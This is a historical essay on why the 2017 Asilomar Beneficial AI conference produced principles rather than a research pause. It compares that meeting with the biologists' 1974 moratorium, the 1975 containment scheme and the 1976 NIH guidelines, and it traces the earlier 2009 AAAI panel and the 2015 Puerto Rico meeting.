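# Why the 2017 Asilomar AI Conference Produced Principles Rather Than a Research Pause

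## The 2017 meeting and the 1975 meeting it recalled

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought about 150 people to the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, to discuss how to make artificial intelligence beneficial. The meeting produced 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of participants. Biologists had met at the same place in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA. They had already held off on certain experiments for months, and their meeting produced containment rules that the main American funder of their work soon wrote into its guidelines. The 2017 participants suspended no experiments, wrote no containment rules and appointed nobody to check whether signatories followed the principles.

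### The biologists paused first and met afterwards

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed to insert genetic material from SV40, a monkey virus, into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. The worry was that a microbe that can live in people might carry new genes out of the laboratory, where nobody knew what those genes would do.

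*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of policymaking in the Asilomar style, describes what followed. Berg organised a first, less famous meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, on laboratory hazards. That year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published the first successful cloning experiment, in which they put recombinant DNA into bacteria. In June 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids wrote to ask the US national academies for guidelines, and the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published an open letter asking colleagues to hold off until they understood the hazards better. Researchers complied, in what Blue and Hogan call the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

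The 1975 conference came seven months later. About 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, spent about four days with a few lawyers and journalists working out the terms on which research could resume. They ended the pause for most of the work, provided laboratories used physical and biological barriers to contain what they made, but kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the containment scheme into guidelines for the research it funded.

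Popular retellings often treat these events as one. The first commenter on Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blog post by a psychiatrist who attended the AI meeting, recalled that the scientists of 1975 "ended up banning a bunch of techniques". The comment is right about the few experiments that stayed off limits, but it gives the impression that the biologists stopped their work at Asilomar. They had stopped months earlier and came to the meeting to find a way to start again.

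Asking why the 2017 participants did not call a pause at Asilomar holds them to something the biologists did not do there either, since the biologists' pause came from the 1974 letter. Nobody had circulated a similar letter about AI before the 2017 meeting, so there was no pause to lift, and the meeting produced no counterpart to the biologists' containment rules. The order was eventually reversed in AI, where FLI published its principles in 2017 and then, in March 2023, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems.

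### What "Asilomar" came to stand for

By 2017 the name "Asilomar" had a meaning well beyond biology. Blue and Hogan describe it as shorthand for responsible self-regulation, in which scientists are the first to admit that their work could do harm and then lead in writing the rules for continuing it. Organisers of later meetings on synthetic biology, geoengineering and human gene editing borrowed the format. Berg himself helped organise the 2015 gene-editing meeting.

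Berg attributed the success of the 1975 meeting to its narrow agenda, which covered plausible risks that technical experts could feasibly address. Critics object to this narrowness. Ben Hurlbut, a scholar whose complaint that the model "gets democracy wrong" gave Blue and Hogan their title, argues that a collective view of the public good should shape a technology, not just the people who stand to profit from it. Some of the original organisers also came to doubt the model. Many of them attended a workshop in 2000 that looked back on its first 25 years, and the participants agreed that it no longer fitted. Opinion on biotechnology had polarised too far for consensus, and commercial interests in genomics had weakened the scientists' claim to govern themselves.

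The name kept its prestige despite these doubts. Cernea Clark (2025) records in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that when researchers returned to the site in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary, the organisers re-enacted a photograph from the original conference.

### The Future of Life Institute and its conference

FLI was less than three years old when it held the Asilomar meeting. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes in *Life 3.0* (2017) how he started it in 2014 with Meia Chita-Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who offered up to $100,000 a year. In January 2015 FLI held its first AI conference, in Puerto Rico, where Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research on AI safety. About 300 teams applied for roughly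 $100 million in total, and reviewers chose 37.

FLI also published two open letters in 2015, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. Blue and Hogan place the organisation within longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe. They interpret the 2017 principles as a means of promoting that view.

According to *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), on FLI's website, the 2017 event consisted of a workshop for the grant recipients followed by the main conference. The workshop opened with a reception on 3 January and continued with talks on the 4th and 5th. The recipients presented work on value learning (getting a machine to work out what people want), on verifying that software does what its designers intend, and on control and governance. Two workshop panels also discussed more speculative dangers. One asked whether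 recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI so that each gain speeds the next, would bring a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. The other, a "red-team" panel, considered what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence.

The conference proper opened with a reception on the evening of 5 January and ended at lunch on the 8th; FLI counts it as two and a half days. Friday was mostly about economics and automation. On Saturday morning, speakers from DeepMind, Google and Facebook discussed whether and how human-level AI would arrive. The afternoon session was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", superintelligence being AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Sunday morning covered law, policy and ethics. There were also two-hour breakout sessions on Friday and Saturday and, according to Slate Star Codex, a lunch session at which each table debated the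 draft principles. No session title mentions pausing or deferring research, though titles are weak evidence of what people discussed. In contrast, the main business of the 1975 meeting was to decide the terms for ending a pause.

Participants also accepted a rule of discretion, which FLI called a "FrieNDA". The organisers published videos and slides only with the speaker's approval, and they discouraged attendees from reporting who had said what.

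Three of the seven members of the scientific organising committee held posts at large technology companies. Peter Norvig directed research at Google, Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft, and Francesca Rossi was at IBM as well as being a professor of computer science at Padua. The other four were the computer science professors Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell, and Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, both of MIT. The sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project and MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. Only the MIT center had an evident tie to a public research funder, the US National Science Foundation.

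### Who came

Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* contains 149 short biographies. Sorting them by each person's main post gives the following count.

| Main employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University | 68 | 46% |
| Company | 41 | 28% |
| Non-profit | 29 | 19% |
| Government or United Nations | 3 | 2% |
| Other | 8 | 5% |

The count is approximate. It gives each person one employer, though many had two. Yann LeCun, for example, ran AI research at Facebook and held a chair at New York University, and Neil Lawrence was on leave from Sheffield to lead a research group at Amazon. The count treats OpenAI, the laboratory that Musk and others had recently founded, as a non-profit, which it was at the time. At least five people on the list worked there, and counting them as company employees would raise the company total to 46 or more. The list includes FLI's own staff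 and omits at least eight people whom Conn names as present, including the Google co-founder Larry Page.

None of this changes the total much from 150. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, which cannot be right. They may have been thinking of the signatories, since Tegmark reports that more than a thousand AI researchers signed the principles after FLI put them online.

Universities supplied the largest group, but the companies sent senior people. Eighteen people on the list worked for Google, its parent Alphabet or DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought in 2014. They included Alphabet's executive chairman, Google's general counsel and DeepMind's three founders. Governments had almost no presence. Jason Matheny ran IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies and was probably the closest counterpart at the meeting to the NIH in 1975. Irakli Beridze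 came from a United Nations institute on crime and justice.

The two Asilomar meetings were about the same size but quite different in make-up. Most people at the 1975 conference belonged to one discipline, and they were discussing their own field's experiments. The 2017 attendee list includes economists, lawyers and philosophers alongside the computer scientists, as well as a campaigner against landmines and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Many of these people ran no AI experiments that they could have agreed to suspend. The gathering was also geographically narrower than the AI field. Slate Star Codex describes the attendees as mostly American and European, and says they realised they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

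### Whether the organisers meant to echo 1975

FLI's written accounts of the meeting do not support the natural assumption that it chose the site to invite comparison with the biologists. Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains the purpose of the conference and the drafting of the principles without mentioning 1975. Conn introduces the event as a sequel to Puerto Rico. Tegmark's epilogue, which he began on the flight home on 9 January 2017, also calls it the "Puerto Rico sequel" and does not mention recombinant DNA. A few weeks later, one of the participating organisations also traced the meeting to Puerto Rico, in Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

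People outside FLI drew the parallel. Cade Metz opened his February 2017 WIRED report with the geneticists of 1975, then wrote that another group of scientists had gathered at Asilomar 42 years later "to consider a similar problem". Blue and Hogan go further and argue that FLI adopted the problematic parts of the older model. They list resemblances in form: an invitation-only conference, a set of guiding principles and, years afterwards, a call for a pause.

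The organisers almost certainly knew about the 1975 conference. Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who spoke at the workshop, had written a long study of it, and the 2015 debate over gene editing had brought it back into *Nature* and the *New York Times*. FLI also named its text the Asilomar AI Principles, which lent it some of the older meeting's standing, whether or not anyone intended this. But declarations are often named after the place where they were written, and the site had practical advantages. It is a conference centre within driving distance of San Francisco airport and Silicon Valley, and Aguirre, who helped to run the event, taught across Monterey Bay at Santa Cruz.

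FLI therefore almost certainly knew of the precedent, but the idea that it chose the venue deliberately remains a plausible guess by journalists and scholars. If FLI had announced a repeat of the 1975 meeting, the absence of containment rules would count as a failure by its own standard. But its written announcement described a follow-up to its Puerto Rico conference, which had produced a list of research priorities, an open letter and a grant programme.

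## What a research pause is: the biologists' agreements of 1974 and 1975

A research pause, also called a moratorium or deferral, is an agreement not to carry out a named class of experiments until a stated condition holds. An agreement that leaves out either the experiments or the condition is not a pause. A pause's strength depends on whom it binds, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. A pause can be entirely voluntary, with no inspector and no penalty, as the biologists' pause was in 1974.

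Suppose some scientists worry about putting toxin genes into bacteria. An agreement to stop until someone has measured the danger is a pause, and an agreement never to do it is a ban. A guideline would allow the work under conditions, for example only in a sealed laboratory. Under a principle, researchers would be asked to take proper care with toxin genes, and two researchers could both claim to follow it while one did the experiment and the other refused. An outsider can tell whether someone has broken a precisely worded pause, ban or guideline, but usually can't tell whether someone has broken a principle.

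Between 1974 and 1976 the biologists and NIH produced three documents, which give different answers to the five questions.

| Question | Letter, July 1974 | Conference statement, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which acts? | Two types of experiment | Work with highly dangerous microbes or toxin genes, and large cultures that could make harmful products | Six classes of experiment |
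| Who is bound? | Scientists everywhere, as volunteers | Individual scientists, as volunteers, until national codes appear | Researchers and institutions with NIH funding |
| Until when? | Until scientists understand the hazards better or can prevent spread | Until better containment exists | Until NIH revises the guidelines, which it reviews at least once a year |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody outside the laboratory | A local committee, grant reviewers and NIH staff |
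| What follows a breach? | No formal penalty | No formal penalty | NIH does not fund work that fails to conform |

### The letter of July 1974

Berg's committee decided on a pause when it met at MIT in April 1974. Its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July and asked scientists worldwide to join the committee in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment.

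One type involved plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their own chromosome. The committee asked researchers not to build plasmids that might bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production to bacterial strains that lacked them. It also asked them not to build plasmids that combined resistance to clinically useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature. The other type involved viruses. The committee asked researchers not to link DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself inside a cell. Bacteria that picked up such DNA might spread among people and perhaps cause more cancer.

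The committee was also uneasy about joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids or to bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. But for these experiments it asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. That request was a principle, and a researcher could follow it and still decide to do the work.

Later accounts often blur this distinction. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, writes that the moratorium delayed three types of experiment. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes a request for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, without mentioning types. The letter supports neither version. The organisers of the 1975 meeting, three of whom had signed the letter, presented a draft to the participants, the *Provisional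 Statement of the Conference Proceedings*. It lists two types of experiment that were deferred and a third on which the committee had advised caution. The organisers then kept all three categories for their own assessment of hazards, which may be why later histories refer to three types.

The correct number matters because the pause covered less research than people tend to think. Some of the signatories had already put DNA from toads and fruit flies into *E. coli*, and the pause proposed in the letter did not cover that work.

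The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better, or until they had adequate methods for preventing the molecules from spreading. The committee set no end date and did not define "better", but it did ask for work that could end the pause. It asked the director of NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee at once to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop procedures for limiting spread, and write guidelines for researchers. It also called for an international meeting early the next year. NIH established its committee on 7 October 1974, and the meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975. The signatories could therefore tell the colleagues they were asking to stop roughly when the field would look at the question again.

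Compliance was voluntary, and the committee proposed no way to check it. Its members agreed to observe the pause themselves, and several ran laboratories doing this kind of work. They admitted that their concern rested on judgements of potential risk, with little experimental data, and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen. Grace and the National Library of Medicine both report that every laboratory observed the pause, but nobody inspected the laboratories, so this means at most that no breach came to light.

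### The conference statement of 1975

The participants at Asilomar agreed that most of the work should resume behind suitable barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out two principles for resuming it. Researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

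Containment came in two forms. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory with equipment and procedures such as safety cabinets, filters and air pressure lower than that outside, so that air leaks in rather than out. Biological containment uses bacteria that cannot survive in natural environments, and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry recombinant DNA into a cell) that can grow only in specified hosts. The organisers expected biological barriers to limit spread the most, because even a well-run laboratory cannot eliminate the chance of escape.

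The statement combined the two forms in four levels.

| Level | Laboratory | Bacteria and vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Also no pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work likely to produce aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes |
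| Moderate | Also gloves, filters on vacuum lines, lower air pressure than outside | In general, only those with an impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory | DNA from animal viruses, mammals and birds |
| High | Airlocks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested ones whose growth researchers can confine to the laboratory | Some experiments that could make a microbe more harmful |

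Some experiments were too dangerous for any of the four containment levels. Researchers were not to clone DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA that contained toxin genes. They were also not to grow more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA that could make products harmful to people, animals or plants. The organisers said that nobody should do these experiments "at this time" with the bacteria, vectors and containment then available. Better containment could therefore end the deferral, which made it a pause rather than a ban.

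The scheme relaxed some terms of the 1974 letter and tightened others. It moved DNA from most animal viruses off the deferred list and into moderate containment, but it kept toxin genes on the list. In the letter, the committee had only asked scientists to think carefully before they used DNA from mammals and birds. Under the scheme, scientists needed a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria for that work.

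Those weakened bacteria did not yet exist. Participants held unscheduled workshops during the conference to design them, and the organisers expected them soon. Until then, anyone who followed the statement had to put off much of the moderate-risk work that it formally allowed. In practice the containment rule prolonged part of the pause. Its end condition was much clearer than the letter's, because a laboratory could test whether a strain survived outside its special conditions, while "better evaluated" was a matter of opinion.

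The statement was hardly stronger than the letter on compliance. Berg and colleagues urged individual scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies had written their own codes. They made the head of each laboratory responsible for telling staff about the hazards before work began, and recommended training and regular health checks. But nobody outside the laboratory was assigned to check whether any of this happened.

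### How the meeting decided

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues described the conference's procedure to the National Academy of Sciences in a separate document, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. They reported that 155 people took part: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, experts who could help assess its hazards, and others whom the session chairmen chose.

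Before the conference, working groups on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms did much of the drafting. Each group met once or twice to write proposals, so participants had specific recommendations to argue over from the start. At the end of the third day, the organisers combined the results in the provisional statement. In the final session, participants went through it section by section, proposed deletions, additions and changes of wording, and voted by show of hands on the amended propositions.

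The organisers reported that an overwhelming majority favoured resuming most of the research under safe conditions, and that agreement on the need for containment was almost unanimous. They gave no vote counts and mentioned no fixed share of votes needed to pass a proposition. Grace records that James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' statement at the end, but their opposition did not stop it. Watson and Lederberg were Nobel laureates, and Watson and Cohen had signed the letter that began the pause.

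Watson had changed his mind soon after signing. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that Watson heckled speakers at the meeting, complaining that they could not even measure the risks. He thought there was no danger and that scientists should get on with their experiments. According to Cobb, most of the others accepted the rules because they feared harsher federal regulation.

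The published statement differed somewhat from the text participants voted on, the *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings*. They had agreed that the organisers would redraft it to reflect the votes and any written comments. The draft had three levels of containment, and the published version had four. The draft also allowed experiments likely to produce toxic bacteria if they took place under high containment, whereas the published version deferred work with toxin genes altogether. The organisers said that the participants had decided to rule out some experiments, so the debate probably made the terms stricter than the organisers had first proposed.

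The organisers had drafted a mechanism for checking compliance, but participants never discussed it at the meeting. Under section 5 of the draft, each American university would have a committee to grade the containment of its laboratories. A researcher would attach the resulting certificate to a grant application, and the reviewers would judge whether the laboratory was safe enough for the proposed work. The organisers conceded that this would not guarantee compliance in every case, but they expected it to work widely if researchers had reasonable goodwill. They left the section out of the published statement because participants had not debated it and it suited mainly American institutions, but they attached an outline of it to their report to the academy.

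The lack of a compliance mechanism in the 2017 principles therefore distinguishes them from the 1975 agreement less than it first appears, because the biologists' published statement had none either. But the biologists had terms precise enough for someone else to enforce, and a funder that had already appointed a committee to write guidelines.

Grace found that the organisers also explicitly excluded military uses of recombinant DNA and the genetic engineering of human beings from the agenda, although both worried people at the time. One working group nevertheless warned about military applications in its paper and recommended an international treaty to ban them. Cobb suggests that biological weapons seemed a settled matter because of the recent Biological Weapons Convention. However, the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were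 involved in it.

The exclusions made agreement easier. Participants knew enough to match an experiment to a type of laboratory, but they could not have used a scale of containment levels to decide whether anyone should alter human genes. As Cobb puts it, the 1975 meeting had one limited aim that could be achieved by a vote. But the exclusions also meant that the statement covered accidents in research laboratories and very little else.

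### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The statement gained force on 23 June 1976, when Donald Fredrickson, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), issued guidelines for the research his agency supported. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) recounts that the advisory committee debated three versions of the text. Another committee, joined by consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, considered the draft at an open meeting in February 1976. Despite their name, the guidelines consisted largely of rules. They assigned permitted experiments to specified types of laboratory and bacteria, and an outsider could use them to check whether a laboratory had complied.

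Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains how the system worked. She was a biochemist at NIH and had helped to organise the Asilomar meeting. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, which meant standard good practice in microbiology, to P4, an isolated facility built for maximum containment. For experiments in *E. coli*, biological containment had three levels:

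- EK1 was K12, a common laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human gut, with suitable existing vectors.
- EK2 was a genetically weakened version. Laboratory tests had to show that DNA on the vector would almost never survive outside specially designed conditions.
- EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments.

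Each type of experiment required a level on each of the two scales, and a higher level on one could sometimes make up for a lower level on the other. A researcher who cut up the whole DNA of a bird and put the mixed fragments into *E. coli* needed P3 and EK2, because nobody knew which genes were in the mixture. If the researcher first purified a single fragment to 99% and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, the requirement fell by one step on one of the scales, to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

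Six classes of experiment remained off limits:

- Cloning DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, or from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk.
- Cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom.
- Using plant pathogens to make recombinant DNA likely to increase their virulence or the range of plants they infect.
- Deliberately releasing any organism that contained recombinant DNA.
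- Giving microbes a drug resistance that they were not known to acquire naturally, if this could make the drug less useful against disease.
- Growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA known to make harmful products, unless the advisory committee allowed an exception.

This list was longer than the one from Asilomar. It also returned to the 1974 letter's position on work that spread antibiotic resistance, which the committee had asked researchers to defer. The 1975 statement had allowed some of that work under moderate or high containment. Singer still described the six classes as deferred, and NIH committed to reviewing the guidelines at least once a year.

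A researcher who wanted NIH money had to pass several checks. The researcher estimated the hazard, chose the containment and described both in the grant application. The university's biohazards committee then reviewed the laboratory, its procedures and the training of its staff, and certified them to NIH with the application and every year afterwards. The scientists who judged the application's merit made their own estimate of the hazard and could refer disputes to the advisory committee. NIH staff had to make sure that no grant or contract went to recombinant DNA work that did not conform, and they had to inspect every P4 facility. Once the work began, the researcher had to report serious accidents and any serious illness among the staff.

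This was close to the model that the organisers had drafted in 1975 and then left out of the published statement. NIH's main sanction was to refuse funding before an experiment began, so it did not have to catch researchers carrying out prohibited work. The sanction put pressure on universities as well as individual scientists, because NIH made nearly all its grants to institutions and held each institution responsible for everything the guidelines required of the researcher.

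The original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. According to Singer, by January 1977 the National Science Foundation, NASA, the Energy Research and Development Administration and the Department of Defense had said that they would apply the guidelines to their own grantees. Privately funded laboratories remained free to ignore them, though Grace reports that companies followed them voluntarily. Britain wrote separate guidelines, which did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

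### One experiment from 1972 to 1976

Berg's own experiment shows how the successive agreements changed what a laboratory could do. It involved the monkey virus SV40, which causes tumours in newborn laboratory mammals. The virus also infects people, apparently without harm. Millions of people received it in contaminated early polio vaccines, and Singer knew of no sign that any of them had suffered as a result.

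In 1972 Berg's group joined DNA from SV40 to DNA from *E. coli*. The natural next step was to put the combined molecule into living *E. coli*, where it might multiply. In Grace's account, the scientist Bob Pollack raised concerns, and Berg gave up the experiment after discussing the hazards with colleagues and friends. Other scientists knew of the decision, but it bound only Berg's laboratory.

Within two years, Berg's restraint had proved inadequate. Time's *Doomsday* reports that scientists were requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up, and that he was "really shocked". He had kept the experiment out of his own laboratory, but others could still do it. A collective pause could prevent that if they joined it.

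The July 1974 letter covered Berg's experiment, because SV40 is a tumour-causing animal virus. It also asked scientists to stop one step earlier than Berg had. He had made the combined molecule and stopped before putting it into bacteria, whereas the committee asked scientists not to link such viral DNA to self-copying DNA.

Under the 1975 statement, researchers could put SV40 DNA into *E. coli* in a moderate-risk laboratory, but only with bacteria and vectors shown to have a restricted ability to grow outside it. These were still being developed, so experiments with the whole viral DNA had to wait. In a moderate-risk laboratory, researchers could still use existing vectors to put rigorously purified pieces of the viral DNA into *E. coli*, if the pieces came from regions shown not to turn cells cancerous.

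The NIH guidelines tightened these terms in 1976. They did not prohibit experiments with SV40, because the National Cancer Institute rated it as a low-risk tumour virus. But putting all or part of its DNA into *E. coli* now required either P4 containment with an EK2 system or P3 containment with an EK3 system. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for certification, so in practice researchers needed an NIH-certified EK2 system and P4 containment, which only a few facilities could provide. The guidelines also covered clones that researchers had already made under the Asilomar terms. If such a clone now required higher containment, its makers had to ask NIH for special consideration.

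The requirement was stricter than the rules for SV40 itself. According to Singer, scientists could handle the intact virus under conditions equivalent to P2, two levels below the level required to put a fragment of its DNA into *E. coli*. The difference reflected the original fear about the experiment, that a bacterium related to those in the human gut might carry the viral genes to places the virus would not reach alone. Once a researcher had cloned a piece of the viral DNA and shown that it contained no harmful region, the work could move to a P3 laboratory, still with weakened bacteria.

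## What the organisers set out to achieve

The organisers wanted to find out what AI researchers already agreed on. The Future of Life Institute gives the purpose of the 2017 conference as "to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist", which allows that there might be no shared vision. The organisers wrote in the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that groups at the meeting had discussed which principles "we could all agree on". They hoped the result would give people material for debate and "aspirational goals".

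The biologists in 1975, by contrast, had to decide what to do about a pause already in force. Without an agreement, the 1974 request for a pause would have stood, with no terms for resuming the work. Researchers who wanted to get back to their experiments therefore had a reason to accept rules they disliked. In 2017, AI research was going to continue whatever the participants decided. A meeting held to find views people already share is also unlikely to produce terms that require some of them to give something up.

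This aim grew out of two earlier meetings, which many of the same people organised or attended.

### The AAAI panel of 2009

AI researchers had met at Asilomar once before to discuss where their work might lead. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, and both men sat on the 2017 organising committee. Most of the panel's 25 members met at Asilomar in February 2009.

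The panel's agenda included limits on research. According to AAAI, the panel was to review fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines and to consider the value of "guidelines for guiding research". In July 2009, the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* reported that the scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to such a loss of control. It also mentioned the idea of doing some research in a high-security laboratory, which would have resembled the biologists' physical containment.

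Neither idea appears in the chairs' interim report a month later. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. One subgroup suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems. AAAI lists that subgroup's subject as "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", but the interim report omits the word "Guidelines".

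In 2009, two of the 2017 organisers chaired an earlier AI meeting at Asilomar and compared it with the biologists' 1975 meeting. They had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was a good place to think and partly for its symbolism, and they hoped to write a report as crisp as the biologists'. But they said the similarities ended there, because the biologists had faced sudden developments and met during a moratorium, whereas AI had made steady progress that its own researchers found "somewhat disappointing". They therefore thought AI did not need what the biologists had done. Their argument rested largely on the pace of progress, so it would weaken if progress sped up.

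When The New York Times asked Paul Berg about the AI meeting, he said that scientists should engage the public early, before opposing sides became entrenched as they had over genetically modified food. The panel proposed narrower outreach, intended largely to reassure people.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

By the time FLI held its first conference, in January 2015, Selman thought the mood had changed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk there, he recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no urgent need to act and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Now, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers thought progress was accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear.

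More researchers saw human-level AI approaching, but Selman reported no consensus on what to do about it. He said the recombinant DNA meeting was different because the biologists' experiments had posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and physical containment had done much to reduce those risks. He thought AI researchers could perhaps agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies. Face recognition already existed, for example, and self-driving cars and automated trading also needed autonomous systems.

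Selman preferred to put safeguards into the AI systems themselves. Developers might prove mathematically that a system would stay within certain limits, or build separate AI modules to monitor it while it ran. He presented these research projects to the audience as opportunities.

Selman's contrast exaggerates what the biologists knew. Berg's committee had admitted in 1974 that it had little experimental evidence of danger, so the risks were immediate only in the sense that laboratories could do the experiments at once. His point about containment is stronger, because the biologists could let most work go ahead behind barriers and name the few experiments that had to wait. His drone example shows that AI researchers could name a dangerous use, but the research behind it also served many harmless ones.

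The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says the conference aimed to identify "promising research directions" that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. Tegmark later wrote in *Life 3.0*, as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, that the goal was "to shift the AI-safety conversation". The organisers kept out the media and barred anyone from sharing what speakers said without permission. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the conference remained private until it was over. The post's writer expected 2015 to be another extraordinary year for "AI risk concerns going mainstream".

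The open letter that accompanied the conference, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends "expanded research" to make sure that increasingly capable systems do what people want. It cites the AAAI panel as a forerunner and does not call for any restrictions, pause or delay. AI researchers therefore gave up very little by signing it, and it eventually gathered more than 11,000 signatures. The signatories included Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who thought fears of superintelligence were overblown, as well as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about it.

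The conference also mattered to funders. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the charity evaluator paused most of its own investigation when it heard about the meeting, attended it, and then reviewed the letter and the list of research priorities. The Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell, helped pay for the 2017 conference.

The 2017 meeting followed much of this design. All seven members of its scientific committee had served on the eleven-member committee for Puerto Rico. The 2015 session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" returned as "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", with almost the same question about how to make a good outcome more likely. Judging by Conn's list of names, at least eight members of the 2009 AAAI panel were at Asilomar again in 2017. That panel had seen little reason to restrict research,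 and the Puerto Rico letter had called only for more research.

### Making the subject respectable

Tegmark explained his strategy in an interview for FLI a few months after the 2017 meeting. In the published version (Davey, 2017, *Transcript*), he said that leading researchers disagreed about when superhuman AI might arrive, if ever, and about what would happen if it did. He found it boring to argue over whether people should worry. He preferred to list the questions that needed answers and find money for researchers to work on them, because questions that would matter in 30 years might take 30 years to answer. He also said that "you can't just start in a vacuum in 20 years" and that near-term work on reliable software would train people for the harder problems.

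Tegmark described the task as winning a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. His advice to listeners was all about increasing that wisdom faster, not slowing the technology. He asked AI researchers to work on safety, donors to pay for it, and politicians to include it in ordinary computer science funding. He did not rule out restraint, and he wanted answers to the big questions before anyone did anything irrevocable. He called the decision whether to create superintelligence the most important that humanity would ever make, but in 2017 he treated it as one for later.

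Such a strategy needs researchers willing to say they work on AI safety. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, thought the conference served partly as "a coming-out party" for AI safety research. A talk on "breaking the taboo" around such work was among the most popular. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his AI safety work from his professor and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

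Alexander thought the programme helped. The organisers placed an afternoon on superintelligence among sessions on less exotic subjects, such as automation and law, so researchers who feared for their reputations could say they had come for those sessions and not to hear Elon Musk speak about superintelligence. The conference drew prominent researchers, many of them publicly sceptical of superintelligence. They heard respected colleagues call for an end to the taboo, and heard the audience applaud.

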